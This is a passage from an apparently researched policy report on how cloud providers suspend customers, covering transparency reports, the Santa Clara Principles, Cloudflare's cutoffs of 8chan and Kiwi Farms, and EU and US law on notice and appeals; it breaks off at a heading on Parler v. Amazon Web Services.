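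A provider could leave suspensions for unpaid bills, suspected stolen credit cards and sanctions out of its DSA report and still comply with the law, because these suspensions usually don't result from anything the customer has stored. Sanctions, for example, usually depend on who the customer is, so a provider may have to cut off a bank in a sanctioned country even if the bank's website is lawful.

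Cryptocurrency mining is harder to classify. The mining program is information stored on the provider's machines, and the provider's terms may forbid it, but its actual objection is to the use of its processors. If one provider reported mining suspensions as content moderation and another left them out, the second would appear to suspend fewer customers. The same problem would arise if a provider cut off a customer for training a dangerous AI model on rented chips.

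The cases missing from transparency reports could easily outnumber the reported ones, because providers automate suspensions over bills and suspected fraud. The missing cases could also include some of the most damaging mistakes. For example, if Google treated the Railway suspension as a computer security issue, it could leave the suspension out of a report on content moderation.

### The common templates

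Until 1 July 2025, companies could largely choose the format of their DSA reports. On that date, compulsory templates from the European Commission took effect, setting a common structure, vocabulary and file format. Akamai's figures end on 30 June 2025, before the templates applied.

The first reports to use the templates cover the second half of 2025. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) examines the reports from eight large platforms, including Facebook, TikTok, X and YouTube. Online platforms must also send a record of each moderation decision to a public database run by the Commission. The paper compares the totals in the reports with all 630 million records that the eight platforms submitted for the period.

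Researchers found problems with formatting, timeliness, consistency and completeness at every platform. Some platforms gave different information in their reports than in the database. X submitted almost nothing to the database for the first 56 days, and half of its records arrived 31 days or more after the decision. TikTok's median delay was 17.6 days. LinkedIn and Snapchat had practically no delay, so prompt reporting is possible at this scale.

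Trujillo and colleagues also found implausible figures. YouTube reported 47 million monthly users in the Netherlands, which has about 18 million people. The templates require a number in that field but can't ensure that it is sensible.

This is discouraging for anyone hoping to learn about cloud cutoffs from the same templates. The eight platforms are among the most closely watched companies in Europe, and researchers could catch their errors only because the database gave them a second set of records. The duty to submit decisions to that database applies to online platforms, which spread their users' content to the public. A company that only rents out servers has no such duty, so outsiders have no individual records to compare with its totals.

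The categories also suit social media better than cloud computing. Free's 2024 report includes a completed copy of the Commission's template, which has headings for animal welfare, hate speech, self-harm and unsafe products. Under violations of a platform's own terms, it lists age limits, geographical requirements, prohibited goods, language requirements and nudity. Phishing has its own line, but cryptocurrency mining, malware and attacks on other computers do not, so a cloud provider would probably have to put many of its security suspensions under "other".

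AI companies have run into the same difficulty. Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models, notes in its *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) that the templates are "not always suitable" for its chatbot service. The report covers only the features of that service that fall under the Act.

### Firms that publish bans and appeals

Some firms voluntarily go further. GitHub, which Microsoft owns, publishes data on the accounts and projects it restricts, the appeals it receives and the restrictions it lifts. GitHub's *Developer policy update* announced full-year 2025 figures and clearer charts. The types of data GitHub publishes are similar to those companies should publish under the Santa Clara Principles, a set of civil-society standards for content moderation.

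GitHub explains that a user can get a restriction lifted by removing the offending material and promising not to repeat the violation, or by appealing and arguing that the decision was wrong. Only a successful appeal suggests that GitHub may have made a mistake, and even then GitHub may have changed the decision because the penalty was too severe, although the user did break a rule. Counting every reinstatement as an error would therefore make GitHub look much less accurate than it is.

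Anthropic publishes totals for its account bans every six months. Between January and June 2026, it banned 11.4 million accounts, received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans (Anthropic, 2026). Its earlier reports allow a comparison over two years.

| Period | Appeals | Bans overturned | Share of appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% |
| January–June 2025 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9% |
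| July–December 2025 | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% |
| January–June 2026 | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% |

The success rate of appeals more than tripled in the first half of 2026, which might mean that Anthropic was making more mistakes, that its reviewers had become more generous, or that more innocent users were appealing. Anthropic (2025) reported 1.1 million bans for the second half of 2024 and 690,000 for the first half of 2025, and the number had grown greatly by the first half of 2026.

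Part of the growth may come from a change in what Anthropic counts. In those two reports, it described bans for violating its usage policy, which lists forbidden uses of Claude. From the second half of 2025, it also mentioned violations of its terms of service and its supported regions policy. A person banned for using Claude from an unsupported country may have done nothing harmful with it. The totals don't show how many bans fall under each rule.

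None of the percentages in the table is an error rate. In early 2026, Anthropic received only about 3.5 appeals for every 100 accounts it banned, and some of those appeals may have concerned earlier bans. If Anthropic decided every appeal correctly and every unappealed ban was justified, it wrongly banned about 42,000 accounts, or less than 0.4% of the total. If unappealed bans were wrong as often as appealed ones, the number would be about 1.2 million.

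The true figure could lie outside that range, because reviewers make mistakes too. It is also unclear how people who appeal differ from people who don't. Spammers may find it easier to open a new account than to appeal, which would leave a higher proportion of innocent users among the appeals. But innocent customers who never saw the notice or couldn't reach the appeal form would be missing from the appeals.

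Appeal success rates also vary a lot between services. Agence Europe reports that online platforms in the EU overturned 30% of the decisions that users contested over two years. A low rate at one company could reflect accurate decisions or a reluctance to admit mistakes. To tell which, someone would have to review a random sample of bans, including those that nobody appealed.

A count of accounts also doesn't measure how much depended on each one. Anthropic's total can include both a person who used a chatbot once and a company that built its main product on Claude. Similar totals from a cloud provider would be more useful with some measure of each customer's size and the length of its outage.

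The table below compares what these companies publish. The AWS and Azure entries cover only what Article 15 requires, so they leave out suspensions outside the definition of content moderation.

| Provider | Government requests | Suspensions | Reasons | Appeals | Reversals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS | EU orders | Content moderation only | Content moderation only | Content moderation only | Content moderation only |
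| Microsoft Azure | EU orders | Content moderation only | Content moderation only | Content moderation only | Content moderation only |
| Google Cloud | In Google's company-wide reports | No dedicated report | No dedicated report | No dedicated report | No dedicated report |
| Akamai | EU orders | No | Types of complaint only | No | No |
| Dataweb Global | EU orders | Included in total actions | Types of notice only | Not in its summary table | Not in its summary table |
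| Free | French orders, partly counted | No | Types of order only | Not in its main text | Not in its main text |
| GitHub | Yes | Yes | By broad type | Yes | Yes, as reinstatements |
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes, as bans | No breakdown of the total | Yes | Yes |

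## Can the Santa Clara Principles be applied to cloud providers?

The Santa Clara Principles are a voluntary standard for internet companies that remove people's posts or suspend their accounts. Their three main parts, Numbers, Notice and Appeal, address many of the problems that suspended cloud customers complain about. Most of the requirements would work for a cloud provider with modest changes. However, the Principles don't require warning before a suspension, and they allow an exception that could exclude many of the customers who most need an explanation.

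A coalition of advocacy groups and academics launched the Santa Clara Principles in May 2018. Fourteen organisations, including Access Now, ARTICLE 19 and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, wrote a longer version in 2021. Twelve companies and services have endorsed the Principles, including Google and two Microsoft services, GitHub and LinkedIn, but not AWS. Endorsement has not meant much in practice, since only Reddit had fully implemented the first version by the time of the revision, according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation's *Santa Clara Principles Open Consultation Report* (2021).

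The coalition wrote the Santa Clara Principles for user-generated content, but the 2021 text, read alone, would also cover suspending a cloud account for cryptocurrency mining. It applies to any enforcement action against a user's content or account for breaking the company's rules. The Electronic Frontier Foundation report describes the relevant actions as responses to what users say or who they are, which a mining suspension is not. The coalition also states that it did not design the Principles as a template for regulation. Applying them to cloud computing therefore means using them for a new purpose.

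The fact that most cloud customers are businesses is a lesser obstacle to applying the principles. The second edition also covers paid content such as targeted advertising, as Rogoff and Maréchal explain in *Santa Clara Principles 2.0*, so it already protects some commercial customers. The coalition aimed its detailed requirements at the largest and most mature companies, which would include AWS, Google and Microsoft. Smaller hosts can use the requirements as guidance.

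### Numbers

| What companies should publish | How it would work for cloud suspensions | Does it transfer? |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts suspended, by country and rule | The same count, with separate figures for projects and single resources | Yes |
| Pieces of content removed or restricted | The provider often cannot see individual items, and they say little about the harm | No |
| Appeals, and how many succeed | The same count, with a separate figure for automated detection | Yes |
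| Accounts restored without an appeal after the company finds its own mistake | The same count | Yes |
| Government demands, by country and agency | The same count, including requests the provider refused | Yes |
| Complaints received, and how many came from bots | Outside complaints, including false ones from competitors | Yes |
| How automated tools decide, and how accurate they are | Accuracy figures, but only a general account of the criteria | With changes |
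| Hate speech enforcement, by targeted group | Not relevant to bills, fraud or attacks | No |

The number of accounts restored without an appeal is especially useful because a provider may notice a mistake before the customer appeals. Appeal figures alone would not include these cases.

The coalition deliberately left out figures on timing. Several governments had been pressing platforms to remove content faster, and the coalition feared that deadlines would lead companies to remove too much. That is a good reason not to measure how fast a company removes content. But commenters on the draft had also proposed publishing how long a company takes to restore something it removed by mistake, which would not encourage extra removals. Cloud providers should report this time, counted until the customer's service is working again, because Railway's outage continued long after its suspension ended.

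The Santa Clara Principles also require companies to have "sufficiently high confidence" in the accuracy of automated systems before letting them suspend accounts. This more general requirement applies to cloud providers unchanged. Without a published error rate, nobody outside Google can tell whether the company meets it.

### Notice

The Santa Clara Principles say that a notice should identify the content concerned and the specific clause the user broke. For a cloud customer, the equivalent of a post's web address is the name of the project, server or access key, along with the time of the suspicious activity. Citing the clause alone may not be enough, because the AWS contract puts several unrelated grounds for suspension in one clause. A customer who received only its number would have to guess which ground applied.

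The notice should also explain how the company detected the problem, for example through an automated tool or an outside complaint. A customer who learns that the case began with a complaint can look for a misbehaving user, while one flagged by software can check for an unusual jump in activity. Providers could safely disclose the detection method because doing so wouldn't reveal what level of activity triggers a flag.

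Under the Santa Clara Principles, a company should name any government agency involved in its decision unless the law forbids it. This rule would be easy to apply to cloud providers, and it would be valuable at a company like AWS, whose contract allows termination at a government's request.

Notices should stay readable after the company suspends the account. Social media companies can usually do this with an email, but a cloud provider may also have shut down the customer's mailbox. One idea in the consultation was to send every notice by at least two methods. The coalition didn't adopt it, but cloud providers should, and at least one method should work outside the provider's own services.

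The principles' biggest gap for cloud customers is that they don't ask for advance warning. Some commenters wanted companies to give notice before acting, at least in some cases, but the final text only asks for notices to be "timely", so a provider could comply by emailing a customer as it turns off the servers. A platform can usually restore a deleted post as it was, but a business that loses its servers without warning may lose sales, unsaved work and customers even if the provider soon corrects the mistake.

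### Appeal

The Santa Clara Principles call for human review by someone who took no part in the original decision. If software made that decision, any employee would qualify, even one who approves whatever the software found. Public Knowledge, an American advocacy group, suggested in the consultation that reviewers should come from outside the original decision-maker's chain of command. Cloud reviewers also need the power to overrule the software, or the software may lock the account again, as happened to Raisup.

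Reviewers of a disputed post should understand the language and culture behind it, whereas reviewers of a cloud suspension need technical knowledge. Someone reviewing SSLMate's case, for example, would have to know why a certificate company logs in to other companies' accounts.

The Santa Clara Principles say that users who appeal should be able to submit new information, see how long the appeal will take, follow its progress and receive a reasoned answer. These requirements can all be applied to cloud providers. The principles also suggest faster appeals for urgent content, such as political posts during an election. Nearly every suspended business will say its case is urgent, so a provider would have to rank appeals by likely harm and put a clinic's patient records ahead of a test server.

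GitHub asked the coalition not to require repeated reviews for users who offer no new information. That limit is reasonable if the user knows what the company found. A cloud customer who has received only a vague accusation can't tell which information would help, and should get those findings before the provider refuses another review.

### The exception for spam, phishing and malware

The Santa Clara Principles allow companies to withhold notice, "for example when the content amounts to spam, phishing or malware", if their published rules explain the exception. Because these are examples, a cloud provider could add cryptocurrency mining, payment fraud and attacks on other computers. It would then owe no notice in many of the cases where it acts fastest and relies most on automation.

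GitHub argued for this exception in the consultation, saying that a detailed reply to spammers or people running botnets (networks of hijacked computers) can be counterproductive, particularly since they may never use the account again. This makes sense for someone who opens fake accounts in bulk, but much less for a long-standing, paying customer that needs its servers back.

The exception also depends on the company identifying the abuse correctly. A provider that withholds notice whenever it suspects malware will also withhold it from customers it wrongly suspects. Even when the provider is right, the customer may have been hacked and need the notice to lock the intruder out.

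GitHub wanted a similar exception for appeals, but the coalition did not add one to the final text. A customer accused of phishing can therefore still appeal under the Santa Clara Principles, though this right is of little use if the customer doesn't know about the accusation.

Providers' practices show that the exception can be much narrower. AWS already tells customers about leaked keys and outside complaints. Cloudflare, which protects websites from attacks and speeds up their delivery, places a warning page in front of a site when it confirms phishing or malware. Starzak's *Applying Human Rights Frameworks to our approach to abuse* explains that Cloudflare may end the service if it believes the customer acted intentionally. A provider can keep its detection methods secret and still tell an established customer which resource and rule are involved. It should withhold all notice only when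 it has strong evidence that an account is disposable or fake.

### The case against policing content at all

Some of the groups behind the Santa Clara Principles think infrastructure companies should rarely police content. Access Now, ARTICLE 19 and the Electronic Frontier Foundation are among more than 50 signatories of Protect the Stack, a statement about the companies that websites and apps depend on, such as internet providers, domain registrars, payment processors and AWS.

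The signatories argue that these companies can't act precisely enough. They write that Twitter can block one tweet, but AWS can only cut off an entire site or account. This overstates the problem, since AWS says in its guidance that it can act against individual resources. But one resource may be the database behind a whole forum, and AWS can't easily remove a single post from it.

The signatories also argue that meaningful notice and appeal are rarely possible, because an infrastructure company often has no contact with the people who write or read the content. That is true of someone posting on a forum that rents its servers from AWS, but not of the forum's owner, who has a contract and a billing address. The signatories accept that a provider may sometimes be able to ask its customer to remove something, but if the customer refuses, the provider's only option may be to cut off everything.

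Their other concerns include the cost of switching providers and the risk that governments will take over any system built for removing content. They also point to overly broad enforcement, such as AWS blocking Iranian users because of US sanctions.

Protect the Stack is about content, so it does not directly address stolen credit cards, attacks or unpaid bills. If a rented server is flooding a hospital's website with traffic, the server's provider is usually the company best placed to stop it. The provider can disconnect just that server, and waiting would harm other people.

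Infrastructure companies can also do too little about such conduct. Spamhaus, which tracks spam and other online abuse, complains that many domains offering criminal services use Cloudflare's nameservers, the computers that help browsers find a site. At one registrar, every domain that Spamhaus had seen on those nameservers had links to phishing.

The signatories' concerns about mistakes still apply to restrictions based on conduct, because a false fraud alert can harm people who did nothing wrong. These concerns are reasons to check the evidence and restrict as little as possible, but not to let attacks continue.

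Dangerous computing is a harder case. Suppose a provider suspects that a customer is training an AI model to help design pathogens. If the customer used a false identity or evaded a limit on computing, the provider can enforce a rule about conduct. If the provider acts because of the information the model may contain, it has to judge that information, and the signatories' worries about vague rules and government pressure become more relevant. The provider may still be right to stop the work if the danger is severe, but it should have a written rule and a reviewer who understands the science.

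### Cloudflare's decisions on 8chan and Kiwi Farms

In 2019, Cloudflare stopped serving 8chan, a largely unmoderated forum, after a mass shooting in El Paso. The suspected gunman appeared to have posted there just before the attack. In *Terminating Service for 8Chan*, Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, called the site "lawless by design" but acknowledged that it might not have broken the letter of the law. Cloudflare gave notice that day and ended the service at midnight.

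Prince was uncomfortable with Cloudflare's decision to cut off 8chan. He wrote that the rule of law requires transparent and consistent policies, and that a private company lacks the political legitimacy to decide which content is good or bad. He also admitted that Cloudflare still had to work out a policy it could apply consistently.

By August 2022, Cloudflare had concluded that this approach was wrong. In *Cloudflare's abuse policies & approach*, Prince and Starzak compared it to a telephone company disconnecting someone for saying awful things. Cloudflare had also dropped the Daily Stormer, a neo-Nazi site, in 2017. After both decisions, authoritarian governments made far more demands that Cloudflare stop protecting human rights groups, and they often quoted its own explanations back to it.

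Days later, Cloudflare blocked Kiwi Farms, a forum where it saw escalating threats against specific people. Cloudflare's *Blocking Kiwifarms* (2022) described an immediate threat to human life. The company had alerted police in several countries but thought their investigations were moving too slowly. It wanted a quick way to involve legal authorities in such emergencies, but none existed, so it made the decision itself.

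The public seems to have received a fuller explanation than the customer. The blog post *Cloudflare Blocks Kiwi Farms* (Initial Charge, 2022) quotes the forum's operator saying that Cloudflare acted without discussion and sent him "a vague suspension notice". He had an obvious interest in criticising the company, but Cloudflare's public post doesn't explain how he could appeal or what would end the block. An emergency can justify acting before hearing from a customer, but the provider should still give these details afterward.

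Tech Policy Press' *Is a Tech Company Ever Neutral?* criticises infrastructure companies for rarely pointing to clear existing rules when they cut off a site. Cloudflare's blocking of Kiwi Farms supports this criticism, since it was an exception to a policy the company had just restated.

Cloudflare applies different rules when it stores content itself. Prince and Starzak accept that the company should restrict some of what it hosts, including malware. They add that if one shop on a large shopping platform broke the rules, Cloudflare would not automatically cut off the whole platform. AWS, Google and Microsoft mainly store and run their customers' systems, so Cloudflare's case for continuing to protect offensive sites doesn't excuse them from enforcing their rules. Cloudflare's approach to the shopping platform is more relevant to them, because it spares shops that did nothing wrong.

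### Balkin's argument for due process

The legal scholar Jack Balkin is less willing to let hosts judge content. His *Free Speech Is a Triangle* (2018) groups hosting services such as AWS with domain registrars and Cloudflare, and argues that these basic internet services generally should not discriminate by content or viewpoint.

One of his reasons is procedural. He compares a company like Cloudflare refusing service over content to an old form of censorship in which officials could stop a publication without a court's decision. The speaker had to wait for permission, while the officials could take their time. Suspended cloud customers face a similar imbalance because they stay offline until someone at the provider acts.

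Balkin places an explicit duty of due process on social media companies and search engines, which can't avoid making choices about content. He suggests starting with the Manila Principles, which civil-society groups wrote in 2015. These require companies to publish clear rules, and to give an explanation and a chance to be heard before removing content. If that is impractical, the company must explain and review the decision as soon as possible afterward. Cloud providers could use the same rule to fill the gap in the Santa Clara Principles on advance warning. To encourage adoption in the United States, Balkin would make part of a company's legal immunity for users' content depend on following such procedures.

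Applying this duty to cloud providers goes beyond Balkin's proposal, but his reasoning supports it. In *Free Speech in the Algorithmic Society* (2018), Balkin argues that companies that write rules, enforce them and punish violations come to resemble governments, so their users expect notice, reasons and fair treatment. He is writing mainly about social media, but cloud providers also write rules, enforce them and punish violations.

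A ban on content discrimination also doesn't protect a customer whom Google wrongly suspects of cryptocurrency mining. Google has to decide what to do about the suspicious activity, so the customer's main protection is a fair procedure.

Companies might object that such duties interfere with their freedom of speech. *Moody v. NetChoice* (2025), a later discussion of Balkin's model, describes owners of private infrastructure as both speakers and governors of other people's speech. But a company that rents out servers has a weaker claim to be speaking than one that selects posts for a news feed, and explaining a suspension would hardly change what it wants to say.

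### What the UN Guiding Principles add

The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights apply to companies in every industry. Principle 31 sets out eight criteria for complaint procedures outside the courts, which should be legitimate, accessible, predictable, equitable, transparent, compatible with human rights, based on dialogue and a source of continuous learning. The criteria grew out of five pilot projects, according to Shift's *Piloting Principles for Effective Company Stakeholders Grievance Mechanisms* (2011).

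An appeal form is not accessible if the customer has to log in to a disabled account to use it. Ipieca's *Effectiveness criteria* explains that a legitimate procedure must have the trust of the people it serves and be accountable for treating them fairly. Meeting this standard is difficult when one company writes the rule, applies it and hears the appeal. The criterion of continuous learning would require a provider to find out why if it repeatedly suspends the same innocent customer.

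The Guiding Principles also go further than the Santa Clara Principles on remedies. Under Principle 22, quoted in a United Nations report, companies that "have caused or contributed to adverse impacts" should help put them right. After a mistaken suspension, this could mean recovering lost data or compensating the customer. The Santa Clara Principles don't require compensation, although one participant in the consultation asked for remedies for damage caused by mistaken removals.

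The UN wrote its Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights to address harms to people's rights, and an online shop's lost sales may not qualify. The principles apply more clearly when a suspension keeps patients from their medical records or stops journalists from publishing. A company's own complaint procedure also cannot replace the courts. Shift's *Pillar 3*, which reproduces the UN text, describes company procedures as a way to get help early, within a wider system based on public institutions.

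### Who should receive notice

When a suspension harms the customer's users, notifying only the customer may not be enough. The Santa Clara Principles recommend notifying other relevant people where appropriate, including by posting a message where the removed content used to be. Such a message would help someone who couldn't open a clinic's booking page work out whether the page had been suspended, the link was broken or the clinic had closed.

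Protect the Stack says that infrastructure companies typically can't leave such messages. Cloudflare did leave one for Kiwi Farms, whose visitors saw a page linking to the company's explanation. According to Prince and Starzak, Cloudflare also tries to link to the court order when it has to block content in a particular country.

This is easy for Cloudflare because visitors' traffic passes through its network. A cloud provider could often do the same for a website it hosts. But phone apps and other companies' software may show only an error, as SSLMate's customers found.

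A public message can also harm an innocent customer. If a pharmacy's website displayed an accusation of fraud, some patients might never return, even after the provider admitted its mistake. The message should normally state only that the provider has suspended the service, and the provider should tell the customer privately which rule it applied and what facts it relied on. Phishing and malware are exceptions, because visitors may need to know that they have already given away a password or downloaded something harmful.

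Providers usually don't know who a customer's downstream users are, and they shouldn't search the customer's database to find out. Customers could register a few contacts in advance, such as a hospital that relies on their software or the operator of a status page hosted elsewhere. The provider could then alert them automatically when it suspends the account.

If just one of a customer's users caused the problem, notifying the customer early might prevent a suspension. A forum owner who learns that one member is distributing malware can remove that member and keep the forum online.

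## What does the law require when a provider cuts off a customer?

The Santa Clara Principles are voluntary, so a suspended customer needs a law or a contract to compel a provider to explain itself. EU law gives many cloud customers a right to a statement of reasons, but usually no right to an appeal. In the United States, customers have little to rely on beyond the contract, which the provider usually wrote. Judges in Seattle and Delhi have heard emergency cases about cutoffs, and neither ordered the provider to restore service.

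### The EU's duty to give reasons

Article 17 of the Digital Services Act, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, requires hosting services to give customers they restrict a "clear and specific" statement of reasons. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, cloud and web hosting both count as hosting. A firm that rents out AI chips probably counts too, since its customers normally store programs and training data on the rented machines.

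This duty applies even to the smallest businesses (Husovec, 2024, *Fair Moderation Process*), although small hosts are exempt from the annual reports required by Article 15 of the DSA. It protects customers in the EU wherever the provider is based. SSLMate and Railway are American companies, so they probably could not have relied on it.

Four kinds of restriction require a statement:

- removing, blocking or demoting particular items of information
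- stopping or restricting payments
- suspending or terminating the service, in whole or in part
- suspending or terminating the account

Because the list includes partial suspensions, a provider that shuts down only one of a customer's projects must still give reasons. Husovec would also include slowing a service down.

However, Article 17 applies only if the provider acts because information supplied by the customer is illegal or breaks the provider's terms. A provider therefore doesn't have to give a statement of reasons when it suspends a customer over unpaid bills or, in most cases, because of sanctions.

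The provider must send the statement by the date the restriction takes effect. Article 17 therefore doesn't entitle anyone to advance warning, and AWS's contractual right to suspend "immediately upon notice" is compatible with it.

Under two of the three exceptions, a provider owes no statement if it has no electronic contact details for the customer, or if the information is "deceptive high-volume commercial content", which mainly means spam. The spam exception is narrower than the one in the Santa Clara Principles, which also mentions phishing and malware. A phishing page on one small website would probably not be high-volume, so the host would have to explain why it closed the account.

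The third exception covers orders from national authorities under Article 9 of the DSA. These orders come with their own duty to inform the customer, so Husovec concludes that the customer should still get reasons, although an authority can delay or limit them.

Article 17 has no general exception for security. A provider that wants to keep its detection methods secret can point out that the statement need only be as precise as "reasonably possible under the given circumstances". That wording might justify leaving out the level of activity that triggers a flag, but it would not justify sending no explanation.

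Companies that only pass traffic along or keep temporary copies of websites fall outside Article 17. Husovec gives the example of a content delivery network, which speeds up websites by storing copies near their visitors. If the network restricts a customer's account, it must follow its published terms fairly, but it doesn't have to give the customer reasons or hear an appeal. Cloudflare would therefore have to give an EU customer reasons for cutting off a site that Cloudflare hosts, but perhaps not for withdrawing protection from a site hosted elsewhere.

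### Article 17 applied to two suspensions

Suppose a small record label in Lisbon keeps its catalogue with a hosting company. Another label complains that the catalogue includes pirated recordings, and the host closes the account. Suppose also that a design studio rents powerful machines to produce animations. Its provider's software wrongly classifies the heavy processor use as cryptocurrency mining and suspends the account. If Article 17 applies to both cases, the providers' statements should contain the following.

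| Required information | Label accused of piracy | Studio suspected of mining |
|---|---|---|
| The restriction and, where relevant, its duration and territory | The host has permanently closed the account | The provider has suspended the account until it completes a review |
| Facts and circumstances | Which recordings, and that a complaint started the case | Which machines, when, and what looked like mining |
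| Who complained | Only if strictly necessary, as it may be in a dispute over ownership | Nobody; the provider found the activity itself |
| Use of automated tools | Whether software identified the recordings | That software flagged the activity, and whether it also made the decision |
| The rule, and why it applies | The copyright law the recordings appear to break | The contract clause on mining, and why the activity seems to breach it |
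| Ways to challenge the decision | The courts, and any appeal the host offers | The courts, and any appeal the provider offers |

A message that cites only "suspicious activity or a Terms of Use violation", as one of Microsoft's did, would not satisfy these requirements. The statement in the table would allow the studio to reply that the machines were producing animations at the time and send the files as proof.

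The label's case clearly falls under Article 17, but the studio's may not, because the article refers to information and mining is an activity. Husovec argues for reading "content" in the DSA broadly, to cover users' behaviour as well as what they post. The Act defines illegal content as information that breaks the law "in itself or in relation to an activity", and he would apply the same idea to breaches of a provider's terms. A mining program could then be information that is incompatible with the terms because of what the customer does with it.

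However, Husovec makes this argument about the Act's definition of content moderation, and he says that definition does not by itself entitle anyone to reasons. Article 17 has its own list of restrictions and its own wording about information. A provider whose terms allow mining with written approval could also say that it doesn't object to the program itself.

The broad reading fits the article's purpose better, because under the narrow one a provider could avoid giving reasons by describing a violation as behaviour. But a court might well prefer the narrow reading.

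Another problem for the studio is that there was never any mining program. It can argue that Article 17 depends on the provider's ground for acting, even if the provider was mistaken. But if the software measured only processor use, the provider could reply that it never judged any information. A customer suspended on weak statistical evidence would then have less right to an explanation than one caught with pirated files.

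It is similarly unclear whether Article 17 covers hijacked accounts, because it refers to information "provided by the recipient of the service" and an intruder may have installed the offending program. If the customer is not owed a statement in such cases, the provider could withhold the facts the customer needs to find and remove the intruder.

It is also unclear whether a provider can send the statement to a mailbox it has just closed. The exception for providers that don't know the customer's contact details doesn't cover a provider that knows an address but has disabled it. The statement must enable the customer to use the available remedies, so one the customer can't open should not count.

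A customer's users might also have some claim to an explanation. Providers owe the duty to "affected recipients", and Husovec notes that this could in theory include people who can no longer watch a removed video, although he doubts that lawmakers had them in mind. Even on this reading, a cloud provider would normally be exempt because it usually has no contact details for its customers' users.

### Reasons without an appeal

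Article 20 of the Digital Services Act gives users at least six months to challenge a decision through an online platform's internal complaints system, free of charge. Qualified staff must supervise the process, and the platform can't leave the ruling on a complaint entirely to software. Article 21 lets users take the dispute to a certified outside body. That body normally has 90 days to decide, and its decision isn't binding.

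Both articles apply only to online platforms, which are hosting services that store information and spread it to the public at a user's request. Under the Act's introductory recitals, cloud and web hosting services should not count as platforms when they only provide the infrastructure for someone else's website or app. An ordinary cloud provider may therefore have to tell a customer about ways to challenge a decision without having to offer one of its own.

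This can lead to odd results. A large online forum that rents its servers from AWS must hear an appeal from a member whose post it deletes. But if AWS shuts down the forum over illegal content, the DSA requires AWS to give the forum's owner reasons, not an appeal. Google must hear an appeal from an EU developer whose app it removes from Google Play, but not from the same developer when it suspends their Google Cloud project.

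Husovec explains that the DSA places heavier duties on services that are larger, closer to the content or more important to society. Platforms make far more decisions about content than companies that rent out servers, but the size of the loss is also relevant. A business can lose much more from a suspended cloud account than from a deleted post. Husovec agrees, to a limited extent, that more severe restrictions should have stronger procedures. He suggests that account terminations might call for a highly structured dispute process, while warning labels would need much less.

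A cloud customer who receives no reasons can complain to the national regulator. The DSA also allows compensation for losses caused by a breach of its rules, but a customer who sued would have to show what losses the lack of reasons caused. For example, a business might prove that it stayed offline for two extra days because it did not know which file to remove. A provider that gave proper reasons for a mistaken suspension would not have breached Article 17.

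Article 14 may help with such mistakes. It requires providers to enforce their terms diligently, objectively and proportionately, and Husovec notes that it applies to every kind of service the DSA covers. If a host closed an entire account over one file that the customer had offered to delete, the customer could argue that the closure was disproportionate.

### The platform-to-business regulation

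An older EU regulation gives business users stronger rights to notice, but it covers few cloud customers. Under Article 4 of the 2019 platform-to-business regulation, an intermediary that suspends individual goods or services offered by a business user must give reasons before or when it does so. If it ends the whole service to that user, it must normally give reasons at least 30 days in advance, but it can act sooner if the law requires it or the business has repeatedly broken the terms. The intermediary must also let the business clarify the facts through its complaints process.

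These rules cover services that connect businesses with consumers (Letslaw, *Digital Omnibus Regulation*), such as online marketplaces and app stores. A shop that sells through Amazon's marketplace would normally get 30 days' notice before Amazon removed it. If the shop instead ran its own website on AWS, the regulation would not apply, because AWS would not be acting as an intermediary.

The regulation may soon be repealed. The European Commission proposed this in November 2025 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify EU digital law. By June 2026, EU governments had largely agreed on this part of the package, according to the Council of the EU's *Guidance for further work* (2026). They agreed their position on the whole package on 21 October, according to the Council's *Digital rulebook* (2026). White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*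 reported that the Council would next negotiate with the European Parliament. MediaLaws' *Digital Omnibus legislative tracker* (2026) lists a committee vote in Parliament on 10 November but no final adoption, so the repeal is not yet law.

Newer laws, including the DSA, partly duplicate the duty to give reasons, but the DSA does not require 30 days' notice before termination. The case for repeal is that these laws already provide much of the same protection, which doesn't justify removing the notice requirement. Kennedys' *Repeals effected by the Digital Omnibus Regulation proposal* warns that some of the provisions the package would repeal have no successor, and predicts that lawmakers will seek transitional rules.

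Austria, Belgium, Italy and the Netherlands have objected to the repeal. In a joint paper available from the Dutch government's Officiële bekendmakingen, they argue that business users would lose an important safeguard against "arbitrary enforcement". Their objection concerns Article 3, which requires platforms of every size to explain in advance when they may restrict a service. Terms that break this rule are automatically void. An EU cloud customer can't use this rule to invalidate a contract clause that vaguely allows suspension for any suspected misuse.

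### The Data Act's model contract

The EU has also drafted standard clauses for fairer cloud contracts, which companies can choose to use. The Data Act, a 2023 law on access to data and switching between cloud providers, required the European Commission to recommend such clauses. The Commission approved a text, the *Draft Commission Recommendation on non-binding model contractual terms* (2025), in November 2025. The drafting covered termination, security, and switching and exit, according to Bird & Bird's *Expert group work underway on Data Act standard contractual clauses*.

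BCLP's *EU Data Act* (2025) explains that the templates are aimed particularly at small and medium-sized firms. These firms also have the least power to get the clauses into a contract. A provider that offers every small customer the same online agreement can omit the clauses, and those customers then have no right to any notice or review the clauses would have provided.

### Contract rights in the United States

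In the United States, the Constitution doesn't require a company to provide due process just because it is large or important. The Supreme Court has applied this principle even to a heavily regulated private electricity company. A customer might have a constitutional claim if government officials coerced a provider into cutting them off, but the customer would have to prove the coercion. Usually, though, the provider is enforcing its own rules, and the customer has to argue that the provider broke the contract or a law.

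Contract terms depend partly on who the customer is. CloudPundit's *Are B2B cloud service agreements safe?*, written in January 2021 by a cloud analyst who once ran an internet provider's abuse department, distinguishes two kinds of agreement. Most small customers click to accept standard terms, and the provider does little or nothing to check who they are. It may suspend them immediately, with minimal communication. Larger customers can negotiate an agreement that gives them more time to fix a breach, and providers often exempt them from automated enforcement.

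Some firms that would qualify for a negotiated agreement never ask for one because they don't know the option exists. CloudPundit also points out that customers usually can't negotiate the acceptable use policy, but may be able to get written confirmation of how it applies to them. This could help a company that tests other firms' security at their request, since its work looks like an attack.

Being a large customer doesn't guarantee protection, however, as Railway's suspension showed. Railway's agreement with Google isn't public, so it is unclear whether Google broke any promise by suspending it.

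### Parler v. Amazon Web Services

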